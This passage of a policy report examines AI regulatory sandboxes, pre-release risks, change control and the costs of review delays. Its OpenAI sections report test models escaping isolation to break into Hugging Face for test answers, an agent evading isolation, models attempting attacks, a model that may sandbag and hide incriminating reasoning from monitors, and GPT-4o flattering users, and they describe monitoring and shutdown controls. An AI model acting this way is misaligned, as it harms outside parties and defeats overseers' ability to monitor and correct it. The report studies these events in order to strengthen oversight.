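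The dispute changed how Utah reviews proposals. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and outside evaluators also run clinical and technical checks on new applicants. The state could have avoided some of the conflict by consulting the people who license doctors before it let software do part of a doctor's job.

Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, criticized Doctronic's contract for leaving the company's accountability for injuries unclear. Utah's AI office replies that every refill carries a licensed physician's name, that companies must have insurance or the means to pay claims themselves, and that patients can still sue. Nolla's contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also forbids user terms that limit the company's liability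 for physical, medical or legal harm.

However, the Doctronic agreement weakens accountability through professional discipline. The licensing division promised not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber on an AI refill, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it means the name on the prescription protects patients less than they might assume. Harmed patients would have to rely on suing the company or the physician.

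### The British and US federal proposals

The British government wants a sandbox that covers the whole economy. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed modifying particular rules for AI products under supervision. The government could later make some of those changes permanent through secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny in Parliament than a full act, according to the law firm Wiggin.

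The Growth Lab doesn't exist yet. In a March 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Holmes pointed out that it needs primary legislation, and the government said it intended to introduce it. In June, a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the scheme as something that "would" happen. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* supports the idea but argues that missing skills and poor data hold back AI more than regulation does.

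In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the White House's science office for relief from federal regulations. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total, while Utah allows three years at most. After ten years, a company may have built its whole business on the waiver, which would make it very hard to end what was supposed to be a trial.

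Federal and state waivers cover different rules. Utah can suspend its own licensing law for Doctronic but not federal law on drugs and medical devices, so *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) also examines the FDA's role.

### The evidence from finance

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from the FCA's scheme. Firms entered it in successive groups, so *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) could compare their funding before and after entry with that of firms that had not entered. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50%. Participants were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

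The FCA chooses its participants, which makes these effects hard to measure. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records 146 applications for the first two groups, of which the FCA accepted 50. Firms that impress a regulator would probably impress investors anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes some of this bias, since the FCA chose both. It doesn't fully correct for timing, because a firm may apply when it is ready to launch, which is also when it looks for money.

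Even if the whole effect is real, it is an effect on firms, not their customers. A company that raised more money and survived longer by selling a harmful product could count as a success on every one of these measures. The study found signs that sandboxes help investors judge firms and reduce regulatory costs. Those are good reasons for a finance ministry to support sandboxes, but they are very little evidence of whether sandboxes protect patients.

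There seems to be no comparable study of funding or safety for AI sandboxes. Doctronic's five months of results are among the closest things to one, but they have no comparison group. Utah could produce much better evidence cheaply. It could ask independent physicians to judge renewals by the AI and by ordinary doctors without telling them which are which. It could also follow both groups of patients for a few months and count their hospital visits. If the trial had more applicants than places, the state could admit people by lottery and compare them with those who weren't admitted.

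### Consent

People in a sandbox are test subjects, though they may think of themselves as customers. Article 61 of the AI Act requires firms to get people's informed consent before testing on them under Article 60. The firm must explain the test's purpose, conditions and length, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can leave at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved.

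Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. In its proposal, Doctronic also promises to tell patients about the programme, ask for their consent and give them access to a human physician at any point. The required disclosures don't include how often physicians have disagreed with the AI. Patients deciding whether to use it would surely find that more useful than extra detail about data.

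Consent also depends on having an alternative. Doctronic wrote in its application that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient who is about to run out of tablets and can't see a doctor for a month may feel unable to refuse. Even if the trial exploits the shortage, banning it would leave the same patient without tablets. The better answer is to make it easy to refuse. Utah says that patients in its pilots can ask at any time for a free consultation with a physician, and it should check how long they wait for one.

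The hospital would have a harder time getting consent for its reply tool, because patients write to the hospital, not to the tool. It could ask them once, when they first open the messaging service, and if they decline, send their messages straight to a nurse. But patients wouldn't have a very free choice if declining meant waiting a week longer for an answer.

### Favoured firms and deregulation

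Only a few firms can take part in a sandbox. Utah has had agreements with at least seven: Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health, Expect Fitness, ElizaChat and Dentacor. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes the last two, which were earlier agreements. A rival that can't get in must follow a rule from which Doctronic is exempt. Utah also requires participants to have enough money, which makes sense if patients may need compensation but excludes some small firms.

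Investors may add to the advantage by treating admission as a mark of quality. Utah tries to limit this by telling the public that an agreement is not an endorsement and forbidding Nolla to imply otherwise in its advertising. But Nolla is allowed to say that it has an agreement, and many customers will take that as an endorsement.

Defenders of sandboxes usually reply that the trials teach legislators how to write a better rule for everyone. Utah's experience offers some support for this. One of its first agreements covered ElizaChat's mental health app for teenagers, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law covering mental health chatbots generally. The participant's advantage is temporary if a trial leads to a general rule, but the objection still holds if the state only keeps extending the waiver.

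Critics also see waivers as disguised deregulation. Whether that is fair depends largely on the rule being waived. A law requiring a licensed person to approve each refill was written before software could check for drug interactions, and it may now keep some patients from medicine they need. But it also ensures that someone with training, who can lose their licence, looks at each case. A state that suspends such a rule should replace it with safeguards of similar value, and Utah has partly done so with physician review, monthly reports and the power to end an agreement at any time.

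The AI office has mixed incentives, though, because its job is to foster innovation as well as protect the public. A failed pilot would embarrass it, and thousands of patients may depend on the service by the end of a pilot that looks successful. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, including some for diabetes. The state should write down before the trial starts which results would make it keep the old rule, and someone outside the AI office should judge whether the trial has produced them.

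## Risks before release and changes after approval

Most mechanisms described so far put the main check just before outsiders start using a system. That is enough only if the experiments before the check are harmless and the system does not change afterward. Events at OpenAI have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### An experiment that escaped

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. They also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence pointed to models fixated on solving the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and had begun containing the damage before OpenAI's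 staff contacted it.

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI concluded from tests it ran after the break-in that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. But a test with those safeguards on would not have measured the models' full ability, so measuring it required a more dangerous test.

A release gate would not have helped either. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the work, a research prototype, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

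METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made this argument 18 months earlier. METR pointed out that testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it. It wanted AI developers to take strong security measures long before release, as laboratories that study dangerous pathogens must. It also objected that a company working in secret exposes the public to risks that nobody outside has agreed to. The same objection applies to OpenAI's test, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in it.

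Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen escapes similar to OpenAI's in their own internal testing. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by stopping research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any of its development over safety until then. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not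 a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also found that Astra, a separate model, might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Smaller-scale training continued during the pause under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the more lasting changes, which were to isolation and monitoring. OpenAI redesigned its research environments so that a model that breaks through one barrier still can't reach the internet.

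Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and some training and testing with tools was not monitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check everything the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If staff can't do so, they are expected to pause the work.

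This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If OpenAI has a fixed number of computers for running and monitoring them, it can run the models about 17% less, because 1 ÷ 1.2 is about 0.83.

The new system soon detected a real escape, though a much smaller one. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. Either the alert was not in the most serious category or staff missed the 30-minute limit. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two more barriers.

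OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model once somebody decides to. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of that decision, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If this system fails, the models stop too. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene, so the system would not have shortened any time that staff spent in September working out what had happened.

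### Three phases, each with its own protections

In November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it protects models from training to release. 日本時事新聞 summarises its three phases:

| Phase | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, the company's source code and other internal systems | The model's own training to behave well, filters and monitoring |
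| External deployment | Whatever outside users connect it to | The same training, filters, and investigation of suspicious accounts |

A model can move to the next phase only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model safe. Models at this stage may not have had their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them in unusually large groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI ran together in one mathematics project. Training also involves too many actions for people to check individually.

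Internal deployment may be the riskiest step, because the model leaves isolation and can affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its next models. OpenAI therefore requires each model to pass alignment tests first. Some tests check for specific faults, such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay records of employees' programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

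OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave each model very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but Astra may just have been better at recognising that it was being tested.

The monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. Astra could also deliberately perform badly in a test without the monitors noticing, at least when OpenAI pushed it to evade them. If later models continue this trend, the research phase will depend more on isolation, which failed in July.

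### Who keeps the freedom to experiment, and who pays

OpenAI's strictest rules depend on how capable a model is and whether it can use tools. A researcher studying a small model that only produces text can probably work much as before. A researcher who wants to study how several frontier agents use a web browser now has to wait for an approved environment, and some experiments may not be possible there.

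This is a sensible boundary, and a hospital could use it too. Staff could experiment freely with invented patients on a computer not connected to the hospital's records. They would need permission for any tool that could read real records, send a message or change a prescription, even if they called the project a pilot. This rule is easier to apply than one based on how serious the experiment seems, because an IT department can check what a tool is connected to.

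The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will cover the cost of the extra monitoring itself rather than bill customers, though customers may still face higher prices or slower improvements later. OpenAI's researchers also lose time. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, after the large training run had restarted. A company under commercial pressure may well restart its most valuable project first and leave researchers with less certain ideas waiting longest. OpenAI did say it was prioritizing safety and alignment work in the move to the new environments.

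Without these controls, more of the burden falls on outsiders. Hugging Face's security team had to contain and reconstruct an attack that began as another company's experiment. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders, but preventing the attack would have been far better.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If so, it has avoided a delay, but the reported escapes in its internal testing are a good reason to want evidence from outside the company.

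### What counts as a change

A system that passes every check can become a different system the next day. Suppose the hospital has approved its dosing tool for adults on one ward. A change to any of the following could make that approval unreliable:

- **Weights.** The developer replaces the model, and the new one handles patients with failing kidneys differently.
- **Instructions.** Someone tells the tool to be brief, and it stops giving a warning that the pharmacists relied on.
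- **Tools.** The hospital connects it to the prescribing system, so a bad suggestion can become a bad order.
- **Users.** A children's ward starts using it.

The hospital can detect many technical changes by comparing version numbers or file fingerprints. These checks would not detect the tool's use in the children's ward, because the software is identical. The tool can also become unsafe without being changed. If the laboratory starts reporting kidney results in different units, the tool may misread every one of them.

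Reviewing every change in full would be slow and would discourage the vendor from fixing small faults. But it is hard to know in advance which changes are small.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and expected users to find the change fairly subtle. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

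The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but those tests could not have revealed the changes' combined effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together they probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

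The combined version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems. The company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the users' approval, and it released the update.

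The user trial was badly suited to detecting flattery, because people often like it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions was reasonable in an emergency, but it was another change with little time for testing.

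OpenAI then concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its launch rules. It can now block a release because of problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, based on expert opinion, even when the measurements look good. The company also added tests for flattery, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

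Some evidence suggests that OpenAI takes the new rule seriously. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, it said the model was dishonest and acted without permission. These are faults of behaviour, but they are much easier to describe than a feeling that a model is slightly off. It is still uncertain what OpenAI would do if a few testers had the same vague unease about a popular model today.

### Approving a change before making it

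US medical regulators have a way to avoid reviewing every update from the beginning. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes its future changes when it first asks for permission to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is guidance rather than binding law, divides the plan into three parts. Here is how the dosing tool's manufacturer might fill them in, with invented details:

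| Part | What it must cover | Dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the model every six months on newer records, for the same drug and the same kind of patient |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each change | Test on 1,000 recent cases that the model has not seen; allow no dangerous dose; run in shadow mode for two weeks; keep the old version ready |
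| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to limit the risks | Newer records show how doctors treat patients now, but they include doses that the tool itself suggested, so it could learn its own mistakes; train it on records from wards that don't use it |

Six months later, the manufacturer retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the hospital gets it without waiting for the FDA, but if the new version outputs even one dangerous dose, the hospital keeps using the old one.

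According to Healthcare Dive, each change must match the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use, and the manufacturer must be able to test it. The manufacturer would therefore need to go back to the FDA before offering a tool for adults to a children's ward.

Replacing the underlying language model is a harder case, because the manufacturer can't describe specifically how the next frontier model will behave when that model may not exist yet. A promise to install whatever its supplier releases next would give the FDA little to assess. These plans are therefore much better suited to a narrow model that its maker retrains on new data than to a product built on another company's general-purpose model. A manufacturer that relies on such a supplier should at least get it to promise to keep the old version available until the manufacturer has tested the new one.

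Even under a good protocol, the tool can get worse if the manufacturer can keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the manufacturer produces ten equally unsafe versions and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after a failure.

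Small losses can also add up. If the rule allows each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the version before it, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. Comparing every update with the version the FDA first authorised would prevent this.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act has a similar idea, but it defines the changes that need a new assessment rather than requiring a separate plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A hospital that makes such a change becomes the system's provider.

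A system that keeps learning after launch can avoid repeated assessments, because changes to it don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Advance planning of this kind could probably cover the dosing tool's six-monthly retraining in both the EU and the US, but extending the tool to children would probably require a new review in both.

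A small, unplanned change is harder to classify. If the vendor rewrites the tool's instructions to make its answers clearer, it is also the first to decide whether the change affects accuracy or human oversight enough to matter, and it has a reason to call the change minor. The FDA faces the same difficulty with changes outside an authorised plan, and publishes separate guidance on when a manufacturer must apply again.

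The transition rules in the EU's AI Act create another bad incentive. Many older high-risk systems are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, so a company may put off an improvement that would bring its product under the Act. A hospital that uses the product could then be left with an older, less safe tool.

The hospital can borrow the useful part of both schemes by listing changes in advance in its own approvals. The reply tool's team might be free to change greetings and layout, but have to repeat the 500-draft test before changing how the tool answers questions about symptoms. Any change not on the list would go back to the review board.

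### Monitoring that leads to action

OpenAI's expert testers noticed that GPT-4o felt wrong, but nobody had decided beforehand what should happen if they did. Monitoring after release has the same weakness if it only fills a dashboard. The hospital needs to settle four things before the dosing tool goes live:

| What it needs | A possible choice for the dosing tool |
|---|---|
| A measured signal | How many of the tool's proposals pharmacists change each week |
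| A trigger fixed in advance | 25 or more changes |
| A named person | The pharmacist on duty switches the tool off; only the chief pharmacist can switch it on again |
| A tested rollback | The previous version or, if that is also unsafe, dosing without the tool |

Suppose the tool proposes 350 doses a week and pharmacists normally change 4% of them, or 14. A trigger set at 25 changes a week would go off by chance about once every four or five years. If a fault doubles the rate of changes to 8%, the trigger has about a 75% chance of going off in the first week and a 94% chance within two. A lower trigger would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff may start to ignore it. The hospital should choose the trigger before launch, so that nobody sets it to excuse a bad week.

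Pharmacists may also change fewer doses because they have grown used to the tool and stopped checking carefully, which would make the tool appear to have improved. The hospital should therefore investigate an unexpected fall as well as a rise, and keep planting dangerous doses to see whether the pharmacists catch them. It also needs a separate trigger for a single severe mistake, which would barely affect a weekly total.

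The person on duty must be able to switch the tool off without calling a meeting. Switching it off unnecessarily wastes some of the ward's time, while leaving a faulty tool on could kill a patient, so stopping it should take less authority than restarting it. The hospital also needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

A rollback may fail the first time anyone tries it. The previous version may be incompatible with a records system that has since changed, or the vendor may have withdrawn it. Restoring the old GPT-4o took OpenAI a day, even though it still had that version and a large engineering staff. The hospital could switch the tool off for one shift every three months and have the pharmacists calculate doses themselves, to keep them in practice and check that the ward can still manage without it. A rollback can't undo doses patients have already taken, so the hospital also needs a record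 of which version proposed each dose, to find everyone a faulty version may have harmed.

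## Speed against assurance: what delay costs and what checks buy

Every check described so far delays release, and a good system could be helping people during that delay. Whether a check is worth the delay depends on a few quantities that organisations rarely write down.

### The value of another test

Further testing pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that the test finds it, and *H* is the harm if the flawed system is released. Monitoring and rollback would prevent a share *r* of that harm even without the test, and *c* is the loss caused by the delay.

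Suppose the reply tool's vendor could spend another month testing a new version. It estimates a 5% chance of a serious flaw and a 60% chance that the test would find such a flaw. A flawed release would do $100 million of harm, and the month would cost $2 million, including lost sales and longer waits for patients. If nothing could limit the harm after release, the test would prevent 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million = $3 million of expected harm, so the vendor should run it. If monitoring and rollback would prevent 80% of the harm, the test would prevent only another $0.6 million, so the vendor should release the new version and monitor it closely.

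With these figures, the test stops being worthwhile once *r* passes one third. If the harm can't be limited at all (*r* = 0), a 3.3% chance of a flaw is enough to justify the month's delay, but when *r* is 0.8 the chance has to be nearly 17%. A vendor can therefore release sooner by making its releases easier to undo.

How reversible a release is depends on the harm as well as on how quickly the system can be turned off. The hospital can turn off its dosing tool in a minute, but that doesn't help a patient who has already had a fatal dose. It can correct a bad meeting summary the next day. So it makes sense to try the summariser early and to test the dosing tool thoroughly before using it. Publishing a model's weights has an *r* close to 0 for any serious harm, because nobody can recall the copies. An organisation that has never practised a rollback should also assume a low *r*, even if it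 has a plan for one.

The same calculation helps to decide when to stop testing. If the vendor's test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 2.1%. A second test that caught 60% of the remaining flaws would prevent about $1.2 million of harm, which is less than the cost of another month's delay. If the second test tended to miss the same flaws as the first, it would be worth even less.

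### Where the sum breaks down

The vendor may have no good estimate of *p*, especially for a new kind of system. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the test is worth between $0.6 million and $6 million, and a team that wants to launch can choose the low end. That is harder to do if someone outside the team gives a separate estimate before anyone calculates the test's value. A short, cheap test may also narrow the range enough to settle whether the full test is worth running.

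If a flaw could end human civilisation and someone treats that harm, *H*, as infinite, any chance of it above zero justifies delaying release forever. An enthusiast can likewise justify immediate release by counting a cure for cancer as part of *c*. Capability thresholds avoid some of this difficulty by requiring safeguards at a stated level of danger without assigning a value to the disaster, though someone still has to decide how much residual risk to accept.

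The costs and harms also fall on different people. If the vendor expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, a test worth $3 million to society is worth only $0.3 million to the vendor, so the vendor will skip a test that society would want. A regulator may be biased toward delay, because it takes the blame for a harmful approval but bears little of the loss from delay. Giving the decision to an outsider can therefore replace too little testing with too much delay.

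### How fast a society should adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine a new technology that makes output grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some industries that use the technology can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one. Crucially, the model assumes that society learns just as quickly even if nobody uses the technology.

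On these assumptions, adoption should start slowly, in the least dangerous industries, and speed up later. In the paper's example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology when it arrives would be unable to stop, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

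Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly when its potential damages are large, and that this result reverses when they are small. One reason for the slower spread is that a better technology's potential for damage also grows faster. The other is that its distant gains are so large that waiting a few years gives up only a small part of them.

The 40-year figure depends heavily on how quickly dangers become apparent, which nobody knows for AI, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. If a coming disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, the formula would give full adoption of the slower-growing technology in under 12 years.

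Without regulation, firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, spreading disinformation might be profitable for a social media company but terrible for democracy. A single tax on all AI use would slow everyone down without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that at least one policy of temporarily barring the most dangerous industries from using AI, while leaving the rest free, would be better than no regulation. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it works more like a temporary high-risk tier.

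In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology, so nobody learns about harms if nobody uses it.

Adopting AI early can be worth a small expected loss because use reveals whether the technology is harmful. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 36% chance of also causing damage of 3 in each period. Gains in the second period count for 90% as much as gains in the first. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.36 × 3 = −0.08 for that period. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.64 ≈ 0.58, and the total is about 0.50.

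If society can't go back, full adoption has an expected value of about −0.15. Adopting at about 44% in the first period, and fully in the second if no harm appears, has an expected value of about 0.05, slightly better than not adopting. So even a pessimist might want a limited trial, and an optimist should be more cautious when the choice is irreversible.

The two models differ mainly in which harms a laboratory can find. Gans argues that laboratory learning works when laboratory conditions resemble those in the world, and works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave over several years. Nurses' growing trust in the reply tool is a similar case. But nobody should release an AI model to find out whether it helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Acemoglu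 and Lensman also accept that society could learn from early use, and suggest experiments in a few industries as a subject for future work.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm can expand its technology but can't reverse the expansion, and it may know more than the regulator. The firm may also gain more than society does from success, or suffer less from failure. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If the firm moves more slowly than the cap allows, it probably knows something worrying, and society benefits from its caution.

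This is a good theoretical argument for staged release with an outside authority setting the steps. However, to set the cap, the regulator must still know enough about the possible gains and harms, the same figures that were missing from the vendor's calculation. Koh and Sanguanmoo also study a single firm, so they leave out the pressure of competition between firms.

### What drug approval shows

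Drug regulators have better figures than AI regulators because they have been counting deaths and side effects for decades. Isakov and colleagues used such figures to calculate approval thresholds, which in the published version range from 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

To get there, they scored each disease from 0 to 1 using its deaths and disability, adjusted for how many people have it. They gave the side effects of a useless drug a score of 0.07 on the same scale and assumed an even chance that a new drug works. Then they looked for the trial that would do the least total harm, counting the patients who take a bad drug during the trial and those who wait for a good one. These figures come from an earlier, 2015 version of the analysis, by Montazerhodjat and Lo alone:

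| Disease | Severity | Best risk of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| High blood pressure heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

A trial for pancreatic cancer should therefore be less than half the size of one for prostate cancer, and easier to pass. The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because one score for side effects can't be right for every drug and the analysis leaves out the money that patients and insurers would waste on ineffective drugs. Still, regulators are becoming more interested in related methods. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, a 2026 commentary, responds to draft FDA guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence.

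Delay may also prevent companies from developing drugs at all. *FDA Drug Review Reforms* (Chorniy, Blair and Bailey, 2020), a brief from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, puts the average approval time at 466 days and reports that a three-month delay is associated with one fewer drug in development for the same kind of disease. This is a correlation, and companies may also avoid some diseases because the science is hard.

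Hurrying a regulator can also cause harm. In 1992 Congress began setting deadlines for FDA reviews, which later became six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers also compared similar drugs, since difficult cases might both take longest and cause the most trouble, and they think the deadlines were at least partly to blame. They suggest that officials had too little time for late discussion and for planning how to warn patients of risks. A hospital board with a ten-day limit should check whether its day-ten approvals cause more problems than the others.

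Chorniy and colleagues want faster approval and more monitoring afterwards, which amounts to relying on a high *r*. This works only if the monitoring happens. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more carefully because they need permission, and a company with more products on the way wants to keep the regulator's trust.

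The system works for drugs partly because a drug is a fixed molecule. Regulators usually know who is developing it, can see that trials are taking place and know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage. But a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. Approval just before sale would also come too late, because an unreleased model, unlike an abandoned drug, can still do harm. Someone can steal it, and the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face is an even stronger example.

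Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are that regulators would struggle to enforce rules on testing and development, and that AI lacks the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval depends. Tests also tend to cover disasters that somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

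Neither obstacle has to be permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators might detect it through the companies that supply the computers. American drug regulation also took decades to develop. The 1906 law let officials remove drugs from sale but generally didn't let them block new ones beforehand, and manufacturers didn't have to prove that drugs were effective until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as compulsory reporting. They concede that this is a poor plan for the most catastrophic risks, since the first lesson could be a disaster that is hard to recover from.

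The United States may already have a rough form of government approval for AI releases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a 2026 opinion piece that the White House's voluntary testing scheme became licensing in practice when the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Fable was unavailable for weeks, and nobody outside knew what standard it had failed or what would satisfy the government. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but says that a formal one would at least have to give reasons and follow a known procedure. The complaint is fair, because an unpredictable delay does more harm than one customers can plan around. But Cato doesn't estimate the harm that the suspension might have prevented.

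### What slow review does inside an organisation

There is little measured evidence from ordinary organisations. Elion's survey of health systems suggests that proposals often arrive faster than decisions, but there seems to be no good count of how many useful projects people abandon because of review. An article from BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, says that teams frustrated by the review process give up on good ideas or bypass it, but does not measure how often.

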